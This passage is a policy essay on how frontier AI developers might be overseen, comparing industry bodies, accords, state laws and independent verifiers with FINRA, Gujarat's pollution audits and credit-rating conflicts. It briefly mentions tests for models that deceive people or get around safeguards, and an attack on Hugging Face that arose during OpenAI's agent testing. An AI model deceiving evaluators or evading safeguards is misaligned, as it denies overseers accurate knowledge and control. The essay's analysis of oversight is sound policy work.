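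FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of its kind. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, whose examiners visited it regularly, and he had chaired the Nasdaq stock market and sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The fraud was in the part of his firm that managed clients' money, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers. But FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

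The SEC had authority over investment advisers but did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated him competently. Having two regulators helped little when each examined only part of the firm and trusted Madoff because of his prominence.

### Why an industry body tends to be lenient

Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (2005) showed in a model that an industry body has a reason to be lenient even if its members compete hard on price. The argument can be put in four steps, with invented numbers:

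1. A broker invests a customer's money and can steal $100 by lying about the result. The industry body investigates some of the cases. A broker it catches must return the money and loses the fee.
2. Customers hire only brokers whose fee is high enough to make honesty pay. If the body investigates 80% of cases, $25 is enough, because a thief has a one in five chance of keeping $125, which is also worth $25 on average. If it investigates only half the cases, the fee must be $100.
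3. Rivals can't undercut that fee. With half the cases investigated, a broker who charged $60 would earn $80 on average by stealing, so customers would expect to be robbed.
4. The body serves its members, so it prefers to investigate half the cases, or even fewer if customers will put up with it. Customers would prefer more investigations, provided that these cost less than they save in fees.

Weak enforcement therefore raises brokers' earnings much as a price-fixing agreement would, although they never agree on a price.

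The threat of government enforcement changes how many cases the body investigates. Suppose that if the body investigated fewer than 70% of cases, the government would start its own investigations and bring the total to 80%. The body then investigates exactly 70%, because its members can charge about $43 at 70% but only $25 at 80%. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that an industry body does just enough to keep the government out. A supervisor that never investigates anyone can therefore still make the industry police itself more strictly, but only if the industry believes the supervisor would act.

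Investors can at least refuse to hire a broker they distrust. People who lose power because of an AI agent may never have dealt with its developer, so an AI industry body would have even less reason than a financial one to be strict on their behalf.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) explain why companies may restrain themselves without a body to enforce the rules. In their model, companies first decide how far to reduce the harm they do. The public then decides whether to pay for a political campaign. If it does, the government sets a compulsory standard.

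If a law would reduce the harm by $60 million and campaigning for it would cost the public $20 million, the campaign is worthwhile as long as the companies do nothing. If they voluntarily reduce the harm by $40 million, the law would reduce it by only another $20 million, so the public gains nothing by campaigning. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the public is as well off as if it had paid for the campaign and got the law. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less the companies have to do to prevent the law. If campaigning cost $50 million, for example, a voluntary reduction of $10 million would be enough.

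Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut toxic emissions faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the model, though such states may differ in other ways.

The model suits pollution better than it suits safety policies. A company that has installed a chimney filter has already paid for it and will probably keep it, but it can easily withdraw a safety policy once the threat of a law has passed, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause.

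The threat of federal regulation is now uncertain, because President Trump wants AI developers to police themselves while many Democrats in the incoming Congress want stricter rules. If both models are right, developers will offer more self-regulation when a federal law looks likely and less when it doesn't, however the risk has changed.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a body without a supervisor

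The best-known plan for an AI version of FINRA came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He ran the company at the time and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

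The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above a threshold as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

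A review before release would have been little help with the Hugging Face attack, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Similarly, Madoff's fraud took place in a part of his business that FINRA did not regulate. Thomas's second essay, written after the attack, proposes auditing models throughout their lives, including models that only the developer uses. Such audits would require much more access to a company's daily work than Hassabis describes.

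Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC.

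The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), citing The Information, says the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced a launch by early December.

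The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. Its planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. They also had not decided who could join, though 李 reports that they did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments.

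The planners discussed well-known candidates to lead the authority, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though they had not approached all of them. A respected leader could draw attention to the authority but would still need a way to make developers comply. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

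### The White House accord and its deadlines

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

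The accord lets the companies decide most of its content. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it doesn't say what an auditor must test. Still, Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. But the commission would have to show that the company had misled people, which is difficult when the company designs the controls it has committed to.

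Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but will find it harder to check whether the minimum standards require anything the company wasn't already doing.

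The companies that backed the Paris declaration on AI safety in November also promised to disclose their models' risks and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary at first; tests compulsory later | Undecided | Six companies that signed | Ten companies so far |
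| Who writes the detailed rules | FINRA | The new body | The new body | Each company, with joint meetings | Signatories, who promise common standards |
| Government approval of rules | By the SEC | Federal oversight, without details | None planned | None | None |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's examiners and the SEC | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps the body too | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Some independent testers |
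| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not announced | None | None |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not announced | None | None |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced | Each company | Not specified |

### The case for a supervised body

Thomas, who was a Harvard law student when he published his first essay in April, proposed that Congress create an industry body with compulsory membership and a government supervisor. He argues that developers cut corners on safety because their rivals do, and that voluntary frameworks can't stop this. If every developer had to complete the same tests, none would lose customers by doing so. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum could become this body, since every major developer except xAI already belongs to it.

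An industry body could also pay enough to hire the people it needs. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than the government normally pays. The body could update a test within days, and the supervisor could still reverse the change. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but says it never has.

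Thomas's July essay also argues for a private body on political grounds. The Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the president would control a new AI agency but could not dismiss the board of a private body. Thomas wants two or three more independent governors than industry governors, and he would let member companies elect the industry governors together so that no company had a seat of its own.

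His supervisor would have more power than a regulator that can only approve or reject. It could order the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the result was inadequate. It could also punish a developer directly if the body did not. DeMarzo and colleagues' model suggests that these powers would matter even if the supervisor seldom used them.

Two of Thomas's suggestions would weaken the body's independence. He would require a majority of the industry governors to approve each new independent governor. He wants governors whom the industry respects, but developers could use this veto to keep out anyone likely to be hard on them. He would also charge a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that the body depended less on any one developer. But Google sells computing power and develops frontier models, so the levy would only partly separate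 the body from the companies it regulates.

FINRA is also a poor guide because it has 3,200 members, while the AI industry has perhaps a dozen leading developers. Thomas expects supervision to be easier with so few, because no developer could go unnoticed among thousands of firms as Madoff did. Punishment would be harder. If FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose among thousands of others. If an AI body suspended one of five leading developers, hospitals, banks and government departments that depended on its models might have to stop work, and the supervisor would be under great pressure to lift the suspension. Fines, or a ban on releasing the next model, would be easier to enforce than a suspension.

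### The case against relying on one

Steele, the US Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions from 2021 to 2024, draws the opposite lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. The record supports him in at least one respect, because FINRA has never had to police brokers alone. The SEC can sue a broker whom FINRA has let off, and the nuclear operators' institute likewise worked alongside a public regulator that could close a plant.

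A supervisor must be able to tell when an industry's rules are too weak. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier's view that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI or judging developers' safeguards. People often cite this weakness as a reason to let the industry regulate itself, but developers would have no reason to fear intervention by a supervisor with the same weakness. The government would therefore need to hire experts even if the industry regulated itself, though a supervisor could manage with fewer than an agency that did all the testing.

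Thomas would build his supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this reason. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and also deal with competition and data protection. They think rules aimed at a few frontier developers may be necessary now but are too narrow for an industry that also depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores. Their agency would probably take longer to set up than a body the companies are already planning.

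People also disagree about who should write the rules. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that AI safety needs public power, with workers and civil society involved. FINRA's public governors give outsiders a majority on its board, but they don't represent any particular group at risk. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who has accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, also says that everybody agrees AI needs rules and that the dispute is over who writes them.

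Zuckerberg objects to central coordination. His public opposition helped stall the draft order, yet he signed the White House accord, which leaves each company in control of its own safeguards. A reasonable argument for this approach is that if all developers follow one standard and it overlooks a danger, they will all overlook it, whereas companies working separately may find different faults. However, a common minimum standard would not stop a company from doing more. Separate efforts also do nothing about a developer that does too little, and the public may be unable to tell which developer that is.

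A supervised body would also face a constitutional challenge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not let a private organisation make binding rules without government control. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body would be legally safest if its supervisor had to approve every rule and could review every serious penalty before it took effect, but these checks would reduce the speed that is the main reason for having a private body.

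### What antitrust law allows an industry body to do

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, predicts that self-regulatory bodies will do much of the near-term work of governing AI in the United States. It identifies antitrust law as the central legal limit on these bodies, because a body that makes rules for competing companies is an agreement between competitors.

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show how much a public supervisor matters. In 1963 the court let Harold Silver, a Texas dealer, sue under antitrust law after the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to him without giving him a reason or a hearing. It ruled this way because nothing in the securities laws required the exchange to treat him like that and the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the court refused to let an investor bring an antitrust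 suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had authority over them and had used it. This immunity had a drawback, since investors had paid those commissions for decades before the SEC ended them that year.

Bodies that only set standards can also expose their members to antitrust claims. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipes. They arranged for about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code, which many local governments copied into law. The steel makers said they were worried about fire safety. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that their campaign was not automatically protected from antitrust law. A standards authority controlled by three AI developers could face a similar case if it adopted a test that open-weight models were bound to fail.

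The legal risk depends on what the Standards Authority does. A shared form for incident reports restricts nobody's sales. An agreement not to release models until they pass a shared test is riskier, because competitors are promising one another to keep products off the market. If members that sell computing power also refused to host a model that had failed, the model's developer could call this a boycott. A 2004 federal law limits the damages standards bodies may have to pay, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

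Congress could solve the antitrust problem by putting the body under a supervisor and exempting its safety rules from antitrust law, as it did for brokers. Thomas suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust law. Under this proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would approve the body's testing guidelines, and the government would buy only from developers that followed them. Developers that earn most of their money from private customers could still decline to join, or could leave when the rules became expensive, as investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary programme before 2008.

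## Who should check the developers, and who should pay for the checks?

Someone has to check whether developers follow the safety rules, whoever writes them. Under the White House accord, each company will choose and pay its own outside auditor, as companies have long done for their financial accounts. Economists have measured how this arrangement affects honesty in pollution auditing and credit rating.

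### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its smoke and wastewater and reported the results to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper, where auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify anyone who cheated.

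Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

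1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees for each audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

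At the plants that kept the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that the plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract suspicion than much lower readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the false reports under the old rules can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms.

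The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for the worst offenders.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. An auditor the plant didn't choose could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and even with repeat measurements, an auditor who wants to be rehired gains from a reputation for leniency. Certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off had achieved little by themselves. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

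The experiment was possible partly because a second visit could expose a false report, since two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get nearly the same number. AI evaluators lack this advantage because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had let investors share ratings without paying for them.

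Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers before S&P did, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they promised higher fees or because they were of lower quality. This is good evidence that the payer influenced the rating, but it does not show that the earlier ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before the switch.

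The conflict of interest was more serious before the 2008 crisis, when a few banks brought the rating agencies much of their business in mortgage securities and could take the next deal to a rival agency. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also made an honest mistake by using models that treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely.

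The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the system in which bond issuers pay for their own ratings. It finds that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies had therefore ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but investors who bought top-rated bonds were relying on the grade itself, which was much too high. An AI verifier could make the same mistake by ranking five developers correctly and passing all five when none was safe enough.

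Changing who pays for credit ratings improves them only if the new payer wants accurate ones. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these investors also gain from generous ratings.

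In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan much like the one in Gujarat. A public board would have chosen the agency that gave each new mortgage security its first rating. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

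### When does a lenient verdict pay?

Suppose a verifier has three developers as clients, each worth $40 million to it in future profit, and one of them submits a model that it finds unsafe. If the verifier fails the model, there is a 50% chance that the client will leave, so failing it costs $20 million on average. If the verifier passes the model, there is a 10% chance that the government will find out and take away the verifier's licence. Losing all three clients would cost $120 million, so passing the model costs only $12 million on average, and the verifier therefore passes it.

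If the government repeated enough tests to raise the chance of catching a dishonest verifier to 20%, dishonesty would cost the verifier $24 million on average, so it would fail the model. Assigning verifiers to developers would work even better in this example. A developer that couldn't choose its verifier couldn't punish an honest one, so the verifier would lose no money by being honest.

If a verifier had 60 clients instead of three, its licence would be worth $2.4 billion, and even a 10% chance of losing it would outweigh the loss of one client. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so each would be an important customer to any verifier.

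Having many clients does not guarantee an auditor's independence, however. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved misleading accounts. The partners who worked on Enron's accounts depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. After Enron and Andersen collapsed, Congress set up a non-profit board to register, inspect and punish the auditors of public companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms at regular intervals, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported that idea.

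### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would give private checkers much more power than an auditor has. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy services from one. A government might, for example, limit the rate at which a bank's AI system approves fraudulent payments. One private regulator might write detailed rules to keep the bank within that limit, while another might use software to sample the bank's transactions. The bank could choose either, and the government would check whether each regulator's customers stayed within the limit.

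Hadfield and Clark propose that elected governments choose the outcome and private regulators compete to find the best way to reach it. They want to address two problems, that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements, and that industry standards leave choices about values to unelected people. They don't claim that their scheme will suit every case. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer of such regulators, though he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed.

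A government can judge the bank's regulator within months because fraud is common. Judging a regulator by how well it prevents catastrophes is much harder because they are rare. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 2% chance. The chance of no disaster in ten years is then about 90% under the strict regulator and 82% under the lenient one. After a decade, both regulators will probably have perfect records, and the lenient one may have won most of the customers.

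Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House in 2025, calls his version "private governance". According to AI Frontiers, he likens it to bank supervision. Developers could choose to seek certification from a body licensed by the government, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people did with their models. If the government revoked the body's licence for negligence, the developers it had certified would lose that protection. This gives developers some reason to avoid a lax body, but until the government acts, victims may have nobody to sue.

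Bank supervision is an awkward model, because American banks have been able to choose their supervisor by changing their type of licence. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, whose failure in 2008 was the largest of any American bank. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

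### What the American laws and bills require

Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Several American laws and bills now use independent verification organisations (IVOs). The table compares three of these laws and bills.

| Scheme | Must developers use a verifier? | Who chooses and pays | Who licenses the verifier | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Yes, the largest ones | The developer | The Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence | The June draft protected the verifiers |
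| Connecticut's pilot | No | The developer | The state's consumer-protection department, for up to five verifiers | Certification helps the developer but doesn't fully protect it |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | A state agency, which can suspend or end the designation | An audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft in June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

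According to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

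An IVO's judgement is more useful than a compliance audit, because a company can follow a weak policy perfectly. But a private firm chosen by the developer would have to decide how much risk the public should accept. Fathom (2026) calls "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" the bill's single public standard, but people could disagree greatly about what is adequate. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make this kind of decision. Congress could do that by setting a limit, for example on how often a model's safeguards may fail in a standard test.

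An unfavourable verdict also needs consequences. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make a company close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could close them. A developer that expects nothing worse than a critical report has less reason to change.

The June draft would have given the verifiers themselves some protection from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That protection would create moral hazard among verifiers, but without it small research groups might refuse the work, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. Congress could protect verifiers from liability for honest mistakes and still let victims sue those that were reckless.

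Developers and legislators disagree about whether private checks are enough. OpenAI supports the independent assessments the bill would require but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside audits alone are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

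Amuse on X worries about a shortage of verifiers. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, a young company could run out of money while it waited. A shortage would also weaken the threat to revoke a licence. If one of three verifiers served half the industry, officials would hesitate to close it, much as they hesitate to let a large bank fail. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market for verifiers every year, including its capacity and independence.

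The state's record, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), shows that California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. AI Frontiers wrongly reports that the bill failed in the legislature; only an earlier version failed. Under that version, the attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law dropped that presumption.

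SB 813 lets an IVO accept reasonable market rates from a developer but forbids any payment that depends on the findings (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). But the auditors in Gujarat were lenient without such payments, because they hoped for more work. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 2028, after working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies have discussed the standards. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but they will also help set the standards by which verifiers judge their employers.

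From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. To limit conflicts of interest, it bars auditors from evaluating their own work or assigning anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the same area at the audited company during the previous year.

The rule on future jobs is weaker. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also reproduces, barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing. The final law only forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. Because they can apply as soon as it ends, they may be lenient during the audit, as patent examiners were towards possible employers.

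The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, but doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The auditor must keep the evidence for ten years, and the state can obtain information if somebody reports the auditor for misconduct. In Gujarat, the regulator received every audit, and independent engineers could compare the readings with their own. California's agency will usually have nothing to compare, so it may not notice a lenient auditor until something goes wrong.

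Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, but they check only compliance. The public may learn from them whether a developer did what the law and its own policy required, but not whether that was enough. Companies that must have an audit usually find and pay the auditor themselves, as they do for their accounts, which is why AI Frontiers prefers insurers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Outsiders usually test a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks through a connection the developer provides. An evaluator with an employee's access could also watch a training run, read what engineers wrote about a worrying result, and ask them about it. This access would cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

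The nearest precedent for an evaluator inside an AI company is the inspector whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at a power plant. That inspector works for a public agency and has a legal right to enter, and the plant's owner can't remove them. The evaluator works under a contract, which determines what they may see and publish and how easily the company can end the arrangement. If the company can remove an evaluator after a harsh report, the evaluator has a reason to soften it, even if unpaid.

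Working beside a company's staff for years can also lead to cultural capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the crisis. He found that its examiners, many of whom worked inside the banks, had become too deferential to the banks. For a similar reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. An AI company could rotate its evaluators too, although a newcomer would need months to learn how the company works and where to look for problems.

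David Sacks has claimed that METR, one of the two groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is not independent. METR answers such doubts by pointing to its funding policy. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Because a favourable report earns it no fee, METR doesn't have the conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had.

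METR may have other conflicts of interest. It can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so it could lose access if it publishes a harsh report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people in this small field often know one another. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and are major donors to AI safety research, so a research group can refuse developers' money and still depend on someone who invested in one.

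A sceptic might also suspect the opposite bias. People who join or fund a group that studies AI's dangers usually believe those dangers are serious, and they may be too ready to find them. So if METR is biased, it is unclear whether it would be too lenient with developers or too alarmed by their models.

Sacks has a point, but his objection applies to nearly everyone with the skill to do the work, including government experts who used to work for developers or hope to do so later, so a ban on all such ties would leave almost nobody to run the tests. Instead, a second group with different donors could repeat a sample of METR's tests, as a second team of engineers repeated the measurements in Gujarat. Developers would have to give both groups the same access, which they could promise in the same contracts.

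### Inspectors who work for the public

The European Commission can inspect an AI model without the developer's permission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

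The Commission has more trouble finding people. Its AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom did not work on the safety of advanced models. The office also promotes European AI, which gives it a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role. In 2025 the Commission offered outside specialists contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Commission therefore also depends partly on private evaluators, but it chooses and pays them itself.

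The EU's code of practice for these models also allows for a shortage of experts. Developers are expected to arrange independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. This exception may prevent a model from being blocked for lack of an evaluator, but it also gives developers less reason to help the evaluation profession grow.

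The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has less legal power. It tests models under voluntary agreements and can't require a developer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the center's director would have licensed the IVOs under the June draft of the federal bill. The bill that the House received gives this job to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

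Money is also short. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became the center. Thomas puts a good AI engineer at $1 million a year, so this would pay for about ten. Most federal civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000, so the center has to attract people who care more about the work than the pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a budget of about £66 million a year, has hired such researchers from leading developers although it pays much less. But it also has no legal power to demand a model.

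Governments have classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. This includes much of what a person would need to know to build a nuclear weapon and many details of how states conduct cyberattacks. An evaluator without security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer on these subjects is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

A public agency could combine its powers with private evaluators' skills. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, as reactor operators pay for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency would use the money to assign an evaluator to each developer and have a small team of its own repeat a fifth of the tests. The agency would need far fewer experts than one that did all the testing itself. All three schemes in the table instead let the developer choose its evaluator.

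A scheme like this would be easier to run with 30 evaluators than with three. If only three groups were qualified, each developer would soon know them all, and the same group might have to work for direct rivals and keep their secrets separate. The agency could repeat only some of the evaluators' work. For example, it could send a model the same 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and check whether the safeguards blocked as many as the evaluator had reported. But repeating tests would not settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so the agency's own officials would have to make that decision and defend it in public.
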